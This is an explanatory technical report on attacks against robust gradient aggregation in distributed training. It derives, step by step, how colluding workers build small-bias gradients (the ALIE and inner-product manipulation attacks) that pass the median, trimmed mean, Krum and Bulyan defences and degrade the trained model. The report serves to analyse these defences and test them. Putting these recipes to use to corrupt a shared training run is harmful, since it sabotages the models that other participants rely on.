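# Small-bias gradient attacks on median- and Krum-based aggregation in distributed training

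## How does distributed training combine gradients, and what do the median and Krum promise?

Distributed training fits one machine-learning model on many computers at once. Each computer, or worker, takes its own sample of the data and computes a gradient, which is a list of numbers, one per model parameter, that gives the direction in which the model's error grows fastest. A central server combines the workers' gradients into one, usually by averaging them, and moves the model a short way in the opposite direction. Averaging gives no protection against a worker that sends false numbers, so since 2017 researchers have proposed replacements called robust aggregation rules. The best known are the coordinate-wise median and Krum.

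In a small-bias gradient attack, several colluding workers send gradients that look like normal variation among honest ones, so these rules do not discard them. The malicious gradients are all biased in the same harmful direction, in every round. *A Little Is Enough* (2019), by Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, introduced the first such attack, and inner-product manipulation followed the same year. How much damage these attacks can do depends on what the rules guarantee.

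### One round of training

Training runs in synchronous rounds, in which the server waits for every worker before updating the model. The vector wₜ holds the model's d parameters at round t, and the loss f measures the model's error.

1. The server sends wₜ to all n workers.
2. Each worker i draws a random batch of data, computes the gradient gᵢ of the loss on that batch, and sends it back.
3. The server applies an aggregation rule F to obtain one vector, G = F(g₁, …, gₙ).
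4. The server updates the model: wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηG, where η is the step size.

An honest worker computes its gradient gᵢ on a random batch of data, so gᵢ equals the true gradient ∇f(wₜ) plus a random error with mean zero, called the honest gradient noise. Let σ be the standard deviation of this noise in each coordinate, assumed for simplicity to be the same in all of them. The total noise, which is the typical length of the error vector, is then σ√d. For a model with a million parameters, this is a thousand times σ. Making the batch b times as large divides σ by √b. Averaging over workers reduces the noise in the same way, and because the honest errors of different rounds are independent, they largely cancel over a long run.

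### The attacker

If the server averages the gradients, one dishonest worker can make the result equal any vector U. With n workers in total, the dishonest one sends nU minus the sum of the other gradients, and the average is then U. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that the same attack works against every rule that takes a weighted sum of the gradients with fixed non-zero weights.

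Computer scientists call a machine that may behave arbitrarily "Byzantine", after the Byzantine generals problem that Lamport, Shostak and Pease posed in 1982. The term covers crashes and faulty hardware as well as sabotage, but the attacks in this report are deliberate. In the standard model, m of the n workers collude, a fraction δ = m/n, and they can send any vectors they like. Blanchard and colleagues also assume that the colluders know the aggregation rule and see the current round's honest gradients before choosing what to send. The server is trustworthy, and colluders cannot impersonate honest workers. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) and most later work assume that the same workers collude throughout the run and that the server does not know which ones they are.

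Theorists assume that the attacker sees every honest gradient because a guarantee against such an attacker also covers weaker ones, as most real attackers would be. They also assume, in the defender's favour, that honest workers draw their data independently from one common distribution, so their gradients differ only by chance. According to Baruch and colleagues, all the defences published by 2019 relied on this second assumption. Where workers hold different kinds of data, as hospitals or mobile phones do, an honest worker with unusual data can look like a colluder, which makes the server's task harder. Unless stated otherwise, the honest data here are identically distributed.

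### The rules on seven numbers

Suppose a model has one parameter and seven workers, two of them colluding. The five honest workers send gradients of 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, which average 1.0. The colluders each send −10. The average of all seven is then −2.14, so the server moves the parameter in the wrong direction.

The coordinate-wise median handles each parameter separately and takes the middle value:

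Gₖ = median(g₁ₖ, …, gₙₖ) for each coordinate k.

In the example the sorted values are −10, −10, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, and the median is 0.9. The trimmed mean also works coordinate by coordinate. It discards the m largest and the m smallest values and averages the rest:

Gₖ = (sum of the middle n − 2m values of coordinate k) / (n − 2m).

With m = 2, this leaves 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.8. The result is a little low because the rule removed the two largest honest values along with both false ones.

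Krum treats each gradient as a point in d-dimensional space and outputs one of the submitted gradients unchanged. For each worker i it computes a score

s(i) = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², summed over the n − m − 2 gradients gⱼ nearest to gᵢ,

and returns the gradient with the lowest score. With seven workers and two colluders each score uses three neighbours. The value 1.2 has neighbours 1.0, 1.4 and 0.9, and its score is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.17. The value 1.0 scores 0.21, 0.9 scores 0.26, and the two ends of the honest range do worse. Each −10 has the other −10 at distance zero, but must then reach across to 0.5 and 0.9, for a score of about 229. Krum outputs 1.2.

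Krum limits the number of neighbours it counts because two colluders can defeat a simpler rule that picks the gradient with the smallest summed squared distance to *all* the others, as Blanchard and colleagues showed. In our example, one colluder sends a remote value, say −100, and the other sends −15.8, which is then the exact average of the seven values. The average of a set has the smallest summed squared distance to its members, so the simpler rule picks −15.8. Krum ignores the far-off value and still returns 1.2.

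Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) point out in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* that the median takes time proportional to nd and needs no estimate of m, while Krum takes time proportional to n²d, because it compares every pair of gradients, and needs a value for m to compute its scores. Krum also keeps only one worker's gradient and discards the rest. Multi-Krum, a variant that practitioners tend to prefer, averages several low-scoring gradients instead.

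### A large lie in one coordinate

Krum measures closeness by summing squared differences over all coordinates, so in a large model a big change to one coordinate can be small relative to the total. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) uses this for an attack. If honest gradients have d coordinates, each with noise of standard deviation σ, the squared distance between two of them is about 2dσ². A colluder instead sends a good estimate of the true gradient, with no noise of its own, and adds a shift z to one coordinate. The squared distance from this vector to an honest gradient is about dσ² + z². Until z reaches about σ√d, the colluder's vector is at least as close to the honest gradients as they are to one another, and Krum may well select it. With a million parameters, σ√d is a shift of a thousand honest standard deviations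 in a single parameter.

A neural network's loss surface has many places where training can settle, and some of them give useless models. The attack exploits this, so training can converge in the formal sense and still produce a useless model. El Mhamdi and colleagues found the attack highly effective on both MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

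A median over that one coordinate would have discarded the false value. Bulyan, the defence El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed in the same paper, therefore combines the two kinds of rule. It first runs Krum repeatedly, each time moving the chosen gradient to a selection set, until the set holds n − 2m gradients. Then, for each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected gradients and averages the n − 4m values closest to it. Later descriptions often call this second stage a trimmed mean, although the values nearest the median need not be the middle ones in rank. At most m of the selected gradients come from colluders, so at least n − 3m are honest. A value a thousand standard deviations away is farther from the median than all of these honest values, so the average excludes it.

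El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that Bulyan reduces the attackers' leeway from order √d to order 1/√d. However, Bulyan needs a larger honest majority. Tolerating m colluders requires n ≥ 4m + 3 workers, which means at least seven workers for one colluder and eleven for two. Its second stage removes only values that stand out within a coordinate, and the attacks of 2019 use shifts too small to stand out.

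### A promise about direction

The formal guarantees for these rules come in two kinds, and the earlier kind concerns the direction of the aggregate. Blanchard and colleagues call a rule (α, m)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α below 90 degrees, if two conditions hold whatever the m colluders send. The first is

⟨E[G], ∇f⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖∇f‖² > 0,

where E[G] is the expected output of the rule and the angle brackets denote the inner product. In words: on average, the aggregate points the same general way as the true gradient. The second condition bounds the size of the output, up to its fourth moment, in terms of the size of honest gradients, so that rare enormous outputs cannot spoil the convergence proof.

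Krum satisfies this definition if n > 2m + 2 and if the noise is small enough relative to the gradient:

C(n, m) · √d · σ < ‖∇f‖, with σ per coordinate.

The factor is C(n, m) = √(2(n − m + [m(n − m − 2) + m²(n − m − 1)] / (n − 2m − 2))). The proof explains why Krum uses n − m − 2 neighbours. If a colluder's vector wins, its score is no higher than any honest worker's score. An honest score might include distances to colluders, which could take any value. But each score leaves out the m + 1 farthest vectors, and since there are only m colluders, at least one of those vectors is an honest gradient that lies farther away than any neighbour. Distances between honest gradients therefore bound every term in the honest score, and those distances depend only on noise, so E[G] lies within C√d·σ of the true gradient.

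For 50 workers with 10 colluders, C is about 19.6, so the requirement is that the true gradient be nearly 20 times as long as the total noise of one worker's gradient. If signal and noise start out equal, the workers need batches about 386 times as large to meet it. Near a minimum, no batch smaller than the full dataset is enough, because ‖∇f‖ shrinks towards zero and the noise generally does not. Blanchard and colleagues interpret their convergence theorem to mean that training reaches a region where the gradient norm is at most C√d·σ, and that inside this region the colluders may use the noise to bias the server's choice. They left open whether C could be made smaller. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the same condition, with the same factor, for Bulyan as for Krum.

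Yin and colleagues proved a guarantee about the final model for the median and the trimmed mean. In their setting, each worker holds N data points and computes its gradient on all of them in every round. For strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with one lowest point, the trimmed mean yields an error of order δ/√N + 1/√(nN), ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on d. No algorithm can achieve a lower order. The median adds a term 1/N, which does not change the order of the error when each worker has at least about as many data points as there are workers. The result also assumes that the noise in each coordinate has limited skewness for the median and thin tails for the trimmed mean. Because workers use all their data in every round, the noise shrinks as N grows, which does not happen in training on small random batches.

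### A promise about distance

The later kind of guarantee drops the comparison with ‖∇f‖ and bounds how far the aggregate can lie from the honest average in any one round. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi introduced the version that most later work builds on. Let ḡ be the average of the honest gradients, and let ρ² bound the expected squared distance between any two of them. A rule qualifies if

E‖G − ḡ‖² ≤ c · δ · ρ²

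for a constant c. With identically distributed data ρ² is 2dσ². The factor δ is the demanding part. It means that the error must fade as colluders become rarer, and that with no colluders at all the rule must return the plain average.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, restated the idea without probabilities. A rule has robustness coefficient κ if, for any n vectors and any subset of n − m of them that might be the honest ones,

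‖G − ḡ‖² ≤ κ · (average squared distance of the honest vectors from ḡ).

The earlier bound follows with c = κ/(2δ), so c stays constant only when κ shrinks in proportion to δ. No rule can have κ below m/(n − 2m). To see why, suppose that n − m workers send 0 and m workers send 1. If the workers sending 0 are the honest ones, the honest values have no spread and the rule must output 0. But the server would receive the same values if the workers sending 1 were honest and m of those sending 0 were dishonest, so the rule must output 0 in that case too. The honest average is then m/(n − m), and dividing the squared error by the honest spread gives exactly m/(n − 2m).

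The table below lists the constants that Allouah and colleagues proved, where r = m/(n − 2m). Its last two columns give the values for 50 workers.

| Rule | κ | 1 colluder | 10 colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 0.13 | 2.7 |
| Krum (adapted) | 6(1 + r) | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| Median | 4(1 + r)² | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| Lower limit for any rule | r | 0.02 | 0.33 |

The trimmed mean's error bound has the factor δ, but the bounds for the median and Krum do not, and their coefficients hardly improve when the number of colluders falls from ten to one. Writing the median's bound as cδρ² would require c to be about 18 with ten colluders and 104 with one. A better proof could not add the missing factor, as an example from Allouah and colleagues shows. Suppose 50 honest workers send −1, another 50 send +1, and a single colluder sends +1. The honest average is 0, but the median and Krum both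 output +1, an error of one honest standard deviation, because the colluder gives +1 a majority. The trimmed mean drops one value at each end and outputs about 0.01.

The table uses an adapted version of Krum that counts one more neighbour than the original. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) explains that this change lets the rule tolerate m < n/2 colluders instead of m < (n − 2)/2. On the seven numbers above, the adapted rule outputs 1.0, while the original outputs 1.2.

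The constants are not final either. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) reduced Krum's constant from 6 to (√2 + 1)², about 5.83, and raised the lower bound on what Krum can achieve. For 10 colluders in 50, the true coefficient of the adapted rule lies between 1.5 and 7.8. They also gave the first proof that Multi-Krum has a finite coefficient, nine years after the rule appeared. For the same 10 colluders in 50, that coefficient is at most 4.4 when Multi-Krum averages n − m gradients.

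To restore the missing δ, Allouah and colleagues also propose nearest neighbor mixing, in which the server replaces each gradient with the average of its n − m nearest neighbours, itself included, before aggregating. This changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most 8m(κ + 1)/(n − m). For Krum, the guarantee improves from 6.1 to about 1.2 with one colluder in 50, but worsens from 8 to 18 with ten. Mixing stops improving the guarantee at roughly one colluder in ten. These figures describe only the proven bound, which may be far from the actual error.

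None of these coefficients contains the dimension d, which makes them look better than they are for large models. The dimension enters through the honest spread, whose expected size is dσ². *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) states that if one assumes only that the noise has variance at most σ² in every direction, the median and the trimmed mean can have an error of order σ√(δd), while the best estimators for high dimensions achieve σ√δ. For 10 colluders in 50, the trimmed mean's coefficient is 2.7. If the error is spread evenly over the parameters, this bound allows the aggregate to be about 1.6 honest standard deviations from the honest average in every coordinate, and it does not restrict the direction of the error.

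## How does the "a little is enough" attack pass as ordinary gradient noise?

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg designed their attack to exploit the error that the per-step guarantees allow. Later authors call it ALIE, after the title *A Little Is Enough*. In earlier attacks, the colluders sent gradients far from the honest ones, such as ones pointing backwards, and the defences looked for these outliers. In ALIE, all the colluders send the same vector, which lies only a small number of standard deviations from the honest mean in every coordinate.

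### Building the malicious gradient

One round of the attack has four steps.

1. Each colluder draws a batch of its own data and computes a gradient as an honest worker would, but does not send it.
2. The colluders pool these m gradients and compute the mean μₖ and the standard deviation σₖ of every coordinate k.
3. They take a number z, which is the same for all coordinates and, as *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) notes, stays fixed throughout training.
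4. Every colluder sends the vector whose k-th entry is μₖ + zσₖ.

The colluders don't need to see honest workers' gradients, so this attacker is weaker than the one in the standard model. Since all workers draw data from the same distribution, the colluders can use their own gradients as a fair sample of everyone's. With twelve gradients, they can estimate a coordinate's mean to within about 0.29 standard deviations (1/√12) and its standard deviation to within about a fifth. The estimation errors are positive in some coordinates and negative in others, while the shift zσₖ has the same sign in all of them. It is less clear how many colluders make a representative sample. A conference reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* asked for a number and complained that the paper did not state whether the colluders in its experiments used only their own data.

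Baruch and colleagues describe workers that send back updated parameters instead of gradients. After a single step, a worker's parameters are w − ηgᵢ, so the two descriptions are equivalent apart from the sign. The sign doesn't affect whether the attack passes as noise, because the normal distribution is symmetric. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, for instance, subtracts one standard deviation from the mean where Baruch and colleagues add. The colluders only have to use the same sign in every round so that the shifts add up.

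The shift is small in each coordinate but large in total. If each of the d coordinates has standard deviation σ, the whole shift has length zσ√d, which at z = 1 equals the total noise in one worker's gradient. El Mhamdi and colleagues' attack put a shift of this length into a single coordinate, while ALIE spreads it evenly so that no coordinate stands out.

The seven numbers used earlier to compare the rules can also illustrate this attack. The five honest gradients (0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4) have mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.30. Suppose the two colluders know these figures and each send 0.70, one standard deviation below the mean, instead of −10. The three values nearest to each 0.70 are the other 0.70, at distance zero, and 0.5 and 0.9, each at distance 0.2, so its Krum score is 0.08. The lowest honest score is 0.09, for the value 0.9. Krum therefore outputs 0.70, although it output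 1.2 when the colluders sent −10. The median is 0.9 in both cases.

### How large can the shift be?

Baruch and colleagues derive z from the median. The colluders want their common value v to be the middle one. A strict majority of n workers is ⌊n/2 + 1⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, and the colluders supply m of it. They need

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m

honest workers whose values happen to lie beyond v. With those s workers, a majority of all values is at v or further out, so the median cannot lie closer to the honest mean than v. The honest workers in question are not accomplices. They are ordinary workers whose batches put them in the tail of the distribution. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) describes their role from the side of the defence: they are farther from the mean than the colluders, so a rule that searches for outliers is more likely to reject them.

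The remaining step is to choose the largest z for which s honest workers can be expected beyond it. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. The version of the paper that the authors first circulated takes the largest z that satisfies

Φ(z) < (n − s)/n.

"A Little Is Enough" gives an example with 50 workers, of whom 24 collude. A majority is 26, so the colluders need s = 2 honest workers on their side. The fraction (50 − 2)/50 is 0.96, for which a table of the normal distribution gives z = 1.75. All 24 colluders then send v = μ + 1.75σ in each coordinate, and Baruch and colleagues conclude that v will be the median "with high probability".

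That conclusion rests on a miscount. The two outliers must come from the 26 honest workers, but the formula divides by all 50. A normal variable exceeds 1.75 with probability 0.04, so among 26 honest workers the expected number beyond that point is about one. The chance that there are at least two is about 28%. Dividing by the number of honest workers gives the correct condition:

Φ(z) < (n − m − s)/(n − m).

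In the example, the fraction is 24/26 and z is 1.43. On average, two honest workers then fall beyond v, and the chance that at least two do is about 60%. To be 95% certain in each coordinate, an attacker would have to reduce z to about 0.95.

The version of *A Little Is Enough* submitted to NeurIPS appears to have used the corrected fraction, since a reviewer who objected to its notation rewrote the condition with n − m in the denominator. Later papers also attribute the corrected form to Baruch and colleagues. For example, *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) uses it for 11 colluders among 25 workers and obtains z ≈ 1.06. Dividing by n would have given 1.41.

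| Workers n | Colluders m | Outliers needed s | z, dividing by n | z, dividing by n − m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.43 |
| 25 | 11 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| 51 | 12 | 14 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 51 | 10 | 16 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

The permitted shift depends heavily on how close the colluders are to half of the workers. When they are just under half, they need only two honest outliers, and a larger system makes the attack easier because more honest workers produce more extreme values. With 499 colluders in 1,000 workers, the corrected formula gives a shift of z = 2.65 standard deviations. With a quarter of the workers or fewer, the colluders need support from so many honest workers that z drops below 0.5.

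### The median and the trimmed mean

For the median, the formula gives only the farthest out that the colluders' values can be while one of them is still the median. Their values shift the median at any distance, as long as they are all on the same side.

Baruch and colleagues' main experiments use 51 workers, 12 of them colluding, so the median is the 26th value from the bottom. If the colluders send values above all the honest ones, the median is the 26th of the 39 honest values, which for normal noise lies about 0.40 standard deviations above the mean. The median is the same whether the colluders send values 1.5 or a million standard deviations above the mean. If they send values less than 0.40 above it, the median moves less. So no one-sided placement shifts the median by more than about 0.40 standard deviations on average, and the colluders gain nothing against the median by sending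 inconspicuous values.

With many workers, this limit and the corrected formula coincide. Since s is then close to n/2 − m, the condition becomes Φ(z) = 1/(2(1 − δ)), which also gives the farthest point to which a fraction δ of colluders can push the median. That point is 0.32 standard deviations from the mean for δ = 0.2 and 0.57 for δ = 0.3. This also explains why the miscount weakens the attack only slightly. In the example with 50 workers, if fewer than two honest workers lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the median falls among the highest honest values, which are already far from the mean. Even if the 24 colluders sent infinite values, the median would be the average of the two highest honest values, about 1.76 standard deviations from the mean.

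A small shift does help against the trimmed mean. Baruch and colleagues tested the variant that forms the second stage of Bulyan, which averages the n − 2m values closest to the median. Suppose 10 of 51 workers collude, with z = 1. They pull the median to about 0.31 standard deviations above the honest mean, so their own values are 0.69 away from it. Only about 20 honest values are closer than that, and the rule averages 31 values, so it includes nearly all of the colluders' values. The result is about 0.5 standard deviations from the honest mean. If the colluders had shifted by 10 standard deviations instead, the rule would have dropped all their values, and the error would have been about 0.19.

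### Why Krum prefers the colluders

Krum does not process coordinates separately, so the argument about the median does not apply to it. Baruch and colleagues reason that in high dimensions even the best honest gradient has some coordinates far from the mean, while the malicious gradient is only slightly off in each. They report that the vector built against the trimmed mean also worked against Krum in their experiments. They do not derive a limit, but an idealised calculation gives one.

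Assume that honest noise is Gaussian and independent across a very large number of coordinates, and let S be its total variance, dσ² when all coordinates are alike. In so many dimensions the random parts of the distances average out, and three values describe all pairs of gradients:

- Two honest gradients differ by two independent noise vectors, so the squared distance between them is about 2S.
- A colluder's vector has no noise of its own, only a shift of squared length z²S. Its squared distance to an honest gradient is about (1 + z²)S.
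- Two colluders send identical vectors, at distance 0.

With 51 workers and 12 colluders, Krum adds up the squared distances to the 37 nearest neighbours. A colluder's neighbours are the 11 other colluders, at no cost, and 26 honest workers. Its score is

26(1 + z²)S.

For z of at least 1, an honest worker's nearest neighbours are other honest workers, and its score is

37 × 2S = 74S.

The colluders have the lower score as long as 1 + z² is less than 74/26, which means z below about 1.36. For z below 1 they win by a wider margin. In general the limit is

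z² < (n − 3)/(n − 2m − 1),

so it rises with every extra colluder. If the colluders estimate the mean from their own 12 gradients, the error in that estimate adds S/12 to each squared distance to an honest worker and lowers the limit only to about 1.33.

The copies help, but the attack can work without them. Baruch and colleagues point out that Krum outputs a single gradient, so only one worker needs to submit the malicious vector. The other colluders supply data for estimating the mean and standard deviations. Without copies, the vector has 37 honest neighbours and a score of 37(1 + z²)S, which is lower than an honest gradient's 74S if z is below 1. Krum favours vectors close to their neighbours. Two honest gradients are separated by the noise in both, whereas a vector near the average is separated from an honest gradient mainly by that gradient's noise. This advantage leaves the colluders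 room to shift each coordinate by up to one standard deviation.

Real gradients do not satisfy these assumptions exactly. Some batches produce less noise than others, and the honest worker with the least noise can have a score well below the typical score, so the true limit may be lower than 1.36.

### How Bulyan concentrates the attack

ALIE contains no large single-coordinate shift for Bulyan's second stage to remove, and the first stage makes the second one weaker.

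With 51 workers and 12 colluders, Bulyan's first stage selects 27 gradients. When z is below 1, Krum's distance calculation leads it to pick a colluder's vector on each run until all 12 are selected, so the 24 gradients left out all come from honest workers. Baruch and colleagues put the colluders' share of the selection at up to 48%, twice their 24% share of the workers. The exact share in this case is 12 of 27, or 44%, and it approaches one half as the colluders approach a quarter of all workers, the most that Bulyan permits.

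In the second stage, the colluders face only 15 honest values, so they can push the median as far as about 1.25 standard deviations instead of 0.40. Bulyan then averages only the three values closest to the median. With z = 1, the median is exactly the colluders' value in about seven out of ten coordinates, and in those coordinates all three averaged values are theirs. Bulyan requires more than three quarters of the workers to be honest, but that majority is largely gone before the coordinate-wise stage begins.

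### The experiments

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on small models, following the set-up El Mhamdi and colleagues used to introduce Bulyan. For MNIST they trained a network with one hidden layer and about 80,000 parameters for 150 epochs. For CIFAR-10 they trained a seven-layer convolutional network with about a million parameters for 400 epochs. They used 51 workers. Without attack or defence, the MNIST model reached 96.1% accuracy and the CIFAR-10 model reached 59.6%. The accuracies in their tables are the highest each model reached during training, even if it later got worse.

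"A Little Is Enough" first measured how much a persistent shift harms training without a defensive aggregation rule. Every worker, honest or not, added z standard deviations to each parameter, and the server averaged the results.

| Accuracy with every worker shifted | z = 0 | z = 0.5 | z = 1 | z = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.1% | 89.0% | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.6% | 28.4% | 20.9% | 17.5% |

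A shift of half a standard deviation reduces the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by more than half, while the MNIST model remains useful at a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. Baruch and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the task. On MNIST, the workers' gradients soon become similar, which makes σ small relative to the gradient. On CIFAR-10, the gradients vary more, so the same multiple of σ is a larger shift in absolute terms. Chance accuracy with ten classes is 10%, so a model at 17.5% has learned very little.

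They then restricted the attack to a minority of workers. On MNIST, 12 colluders sent a shift of z = 1.5. Krum did worst, followed by Bulyan and the trimmed mean, and plain averaging did best. The order was the same on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the workers colluding and z = 1. The reported drops are relative to the accuracy without an attack, since accuracy can't fall 66 points from 59.6%. In the table below, the first column of figures applies the Gaussian assumptions to 10 colluders among 51 workers, and the last converts the reported drops into accuracies.

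| Rule | Calculated shift per coordinate | Reported relative drop | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.2σ | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5σ | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 0.8σ | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 1.0σ | 66% | 20% |

Defenses with larger calculated shifts lost more accuracy, and the results agree fairly well with the runs in which every worker was shifted. If Krum picks the colluders' vector in nearly every round, the model should train as though all the workers had sent it. Accuracy was about 20% for Krum under attack and 20.9% when all workers were shifted by one standard deviation. The trimmed mean, with a calculated shift of 0.5 standard deviations, reached 33%, compared with 28.4% when all workers were shifted by that much.

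Plain averaging performs best because it dilutes the colluders' gradients with everyone else's. The attack shifts the average by the colluders' share of the workers multiplied by z, which is 0.2σ on CIFAR-10 and, as Baruch and colleagues calculate, 1.5 × 0.24 = 0.36σ on MNIST. The robust rules discard honest gradients as outliers, which gives the colluders more weight than their share of the workers. Averaging still lost 28% on CIFAR-10. An average of 51 gradients has random noise of about 0.14σ per coordinate, so a shift of 0.2σ is not much larger, but it has the same sign in every round.

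Going back to averaging would not protect the server, because a single colluder can control the average. Baruch and colleagues also describe a hybrid attack for an attacker who does not know which rule the server uses. One colluder sends a huge gradient to corrupt the average, and the rest carry out ALIE. The huge gradient succeeds if the server averages, while a robust rule discards that gradient but admits the others.

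On CIFAR-10 they also varied the number of colluders with z held at 1. Krum lost 33% of its accuracy with 5% of the workers colluding (two or three out of 51). With so few colluders, the idealised limit on z is between 1.02 and 1.04, so at z = 1 the malicious vector and the honest ones are almost tied. Krum would then pick the malicious vector in some rounds and an honest one in others, which fits a loss half as large as with 20% colluding.

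### Shifts larger than the formula permits

Baruch and colleagues introduce z = 1.5 as a cautious choice, slightly below the 1.75 of their example, to leave room for errors in the estimated means and standard deviations. But the example has 24 colluders among 50 workers, while the experiments have 12 among 51, for which their formula gives 0.60 and the corrected formula gives 0.36. On CIFAR-10 they used z = 1, where the two formulas give 0.49 and 0.28. The attack worked with shifts two to four times as large as the formulas allow.

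One reason is that the formula describes when the colluders' value becomes the median, and none of the robust rules in the experiments outputs the median. The trimmed mean averages a wide band around it. With 12 colluders among 51, the Gaussian calculation puts all of them inside the band up to a z of about 0.9, and all of them outside it only beyond about 1.5. Krum's limit is calculated from distances and is 1.36. Baruch and colleagues justify the larger shift for Bulyan on the grounds that the relevant group is the gradients it selects, almost half of which can come from colluders. With 12 colluders among 27 selected gradients, their formula gives 1.45 and the corrected one gives 1.11. Their choice of 1.5 is therefore close to what their formula gives for Bulyan, but well above what it gives for the trimmed mean alone.

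The MNIST experiment remains hard to explain this way. At z = 1.5 a colluder's Krum score in the idealised model is 84.5S, higher than the honest 74S, yet Baruch and colleagues report that Krum selected the malicious vector. Real gradient noise is not independent across coordinates, which may account for the difference. The software could also matter, because a program that adds up plain distances instead of squared ones would select a colluder up to a z of about 1.75. The trimmed mean result is similarly puzzling. At z = 1.5 the colluders are at the very edge of the band, and the calculated shift is about 0.3σ, slightly less than the 0.35σ of plain averaging with 12 colluders in 51, yet averaging did better in the experiment.

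Some of the accuracy loss that looks like damage from the attack may come from the aggregation rules themselves. Baruch and colleagues compare every run with plain averaging under no attack, and give no results for Krum or Bulyan without colluders. Krum trains on one worker's noisy gradient at a time and would probably lose some accuracy anyway. The trimmed mean seems to lose little on its own. It still reached 57.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a backdoor variant of the attack, in which the colluders shift parameters by at most 0.2 standard deviations to teach the model a chosen mistake.

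Later researchers have mostly set z by hand. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* uses 1. *FedSECA* (2024) reports that the z from the formula was ineffective in a cross-silo setting, where a few institutions train a model together, and instead chooses a value of about 1 based on how much it harms an undefended model. The formula can fail completely in small groups. With five participants and one colluder, the corrected version gives z = 0, so the colluder would send the honest mean. *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* (2024) repeats the MNIST test with 30% colluders and z = 1.5, whereas the corrected formula allows 0.57 for that share in a large system. It finds that the trimmed mean and Krum lose accuracy markedly after the early iterations. This supports the original finding that large shifts work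 on MNIST, but the experiment uses the same easy dataset and appears in a paper that proposes a rival defence.

### What the attack does to the guarantees

ALIE is consistent with the theorems about Krum. Krum's guarantee about direction holds only when the true gradient is longer than C√d·σ, where C is about 23.5 for 51 workers with 12 colluders. Under that condition, a shift at Krum's idealised limit of 1.36 has a length of 1.36σ√d, which is less than 6% of the gradient's length and too small to reverse the update. The attack succeeds because training on small batches does not satisfy the condition. A reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* objected that it might be a tautology to say defences fail outside their assumptions. The same reviewer saw the paper's main contribution in the observation that honest gradients may vary too much for robust statistics to work, and wanted more analysis of it.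 The paper's area chair likewise wrote that some of the attacked methods may still be robust in their original setting.

The objection is logically fair, but it does not help someone who has to train a model. Baruch and colleagues tested the defences on the same architectures and datasets that El Mhamdi and colleagues had used to show that Bulyan works. If the noise was too large for the theory to apply there, the theory did not cover El Mhamdi and colleagues' experiments either.

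Another reviewer criticised the claim to defeat "all existing defenses". DRACO, published in 2018, gives the same computation to several workers and uses the redundancy to recover the correct gradient. It makes no assumption about what the colluders send, so they gain nothing by hiding in the noise. The abstract of the conference version of *A Little Is Enough* limits the claim to most defences, those that use robust statistics to discard values far from the mean.

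The reviewer also judged that tests of three models on small datasets, with one fixed system of workers, were too little to validate an attack. The conference version adds CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes. According to its abstract, fewer than 25% of workers colluding can cut accuracy by 50% on all three datasets. For MNIST, this loss is much larger than in the earlier version, where even a shift of 1.5 standard deviations by every worker left accuracy at 77.8%, a relative loss of 19%. The size of the damage on MNIST therefore depends strongly on details of the set-up. The ranking of the rules on CIFAR-10 is better supported, because the distance and median calculations lead to the same order.

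## How does inner-product manipulation reverse the direction of descent?

ALIE shifts every coordinate the same way regardless of which direction the model needs to move, whereas inner-product manipulation (IPM), the other founding attack of 2019, tries to reverse that direction. The colluders send a reversed copy of the honest gradient, and if it gets through the aggregation rule, the server's update raises the loss instead of lowering it. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) used IPM to break both the median and Krum in *Fall of Empires*.

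### Why a distance bound does not fix the direction

For a small step size η, one update changes the loss by

f(w − ηG) − f(w) ≈ −η⟨∇f(w), G⟩.

The loss falls if the inner product of the true gradient and the aggregate is positive, and rises if it is negative. Suppose a rule guarantees only that G lies within a distance r of the true gradient. Then

⟨∇f, G⟩ ≥ ‖∇f‖ · (‖∇f‖ − r),

and the right-hand side is positive only while the gradient is longer than r. Take a model with one parameter and r = 2. When the true gradient is 10, the aggregate lies between 8 and 12, and the update goes the right way. When the true gradient is 1, the aggregate lies between −1 and 3, and the update may go backwards.

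The reversed vector −ε∇f is at distance (1 + ε)‖∇f‖ from the true gradient. This distance shrinks with the gradient as training approaches a minimum, so the reversed vector eventually falls within any fixed limit on distance from the true gradient.

The proven limits can also be very loose. For 12 colluders among 25 workers, the median's robustness coefficient from Allouah and colleagues is 676. The bound then allows the aggregate to lie up to 26 times the honest spread from the honest average, so it guarantees the right direction only if the honest average is more than 26 times as long as that spread.

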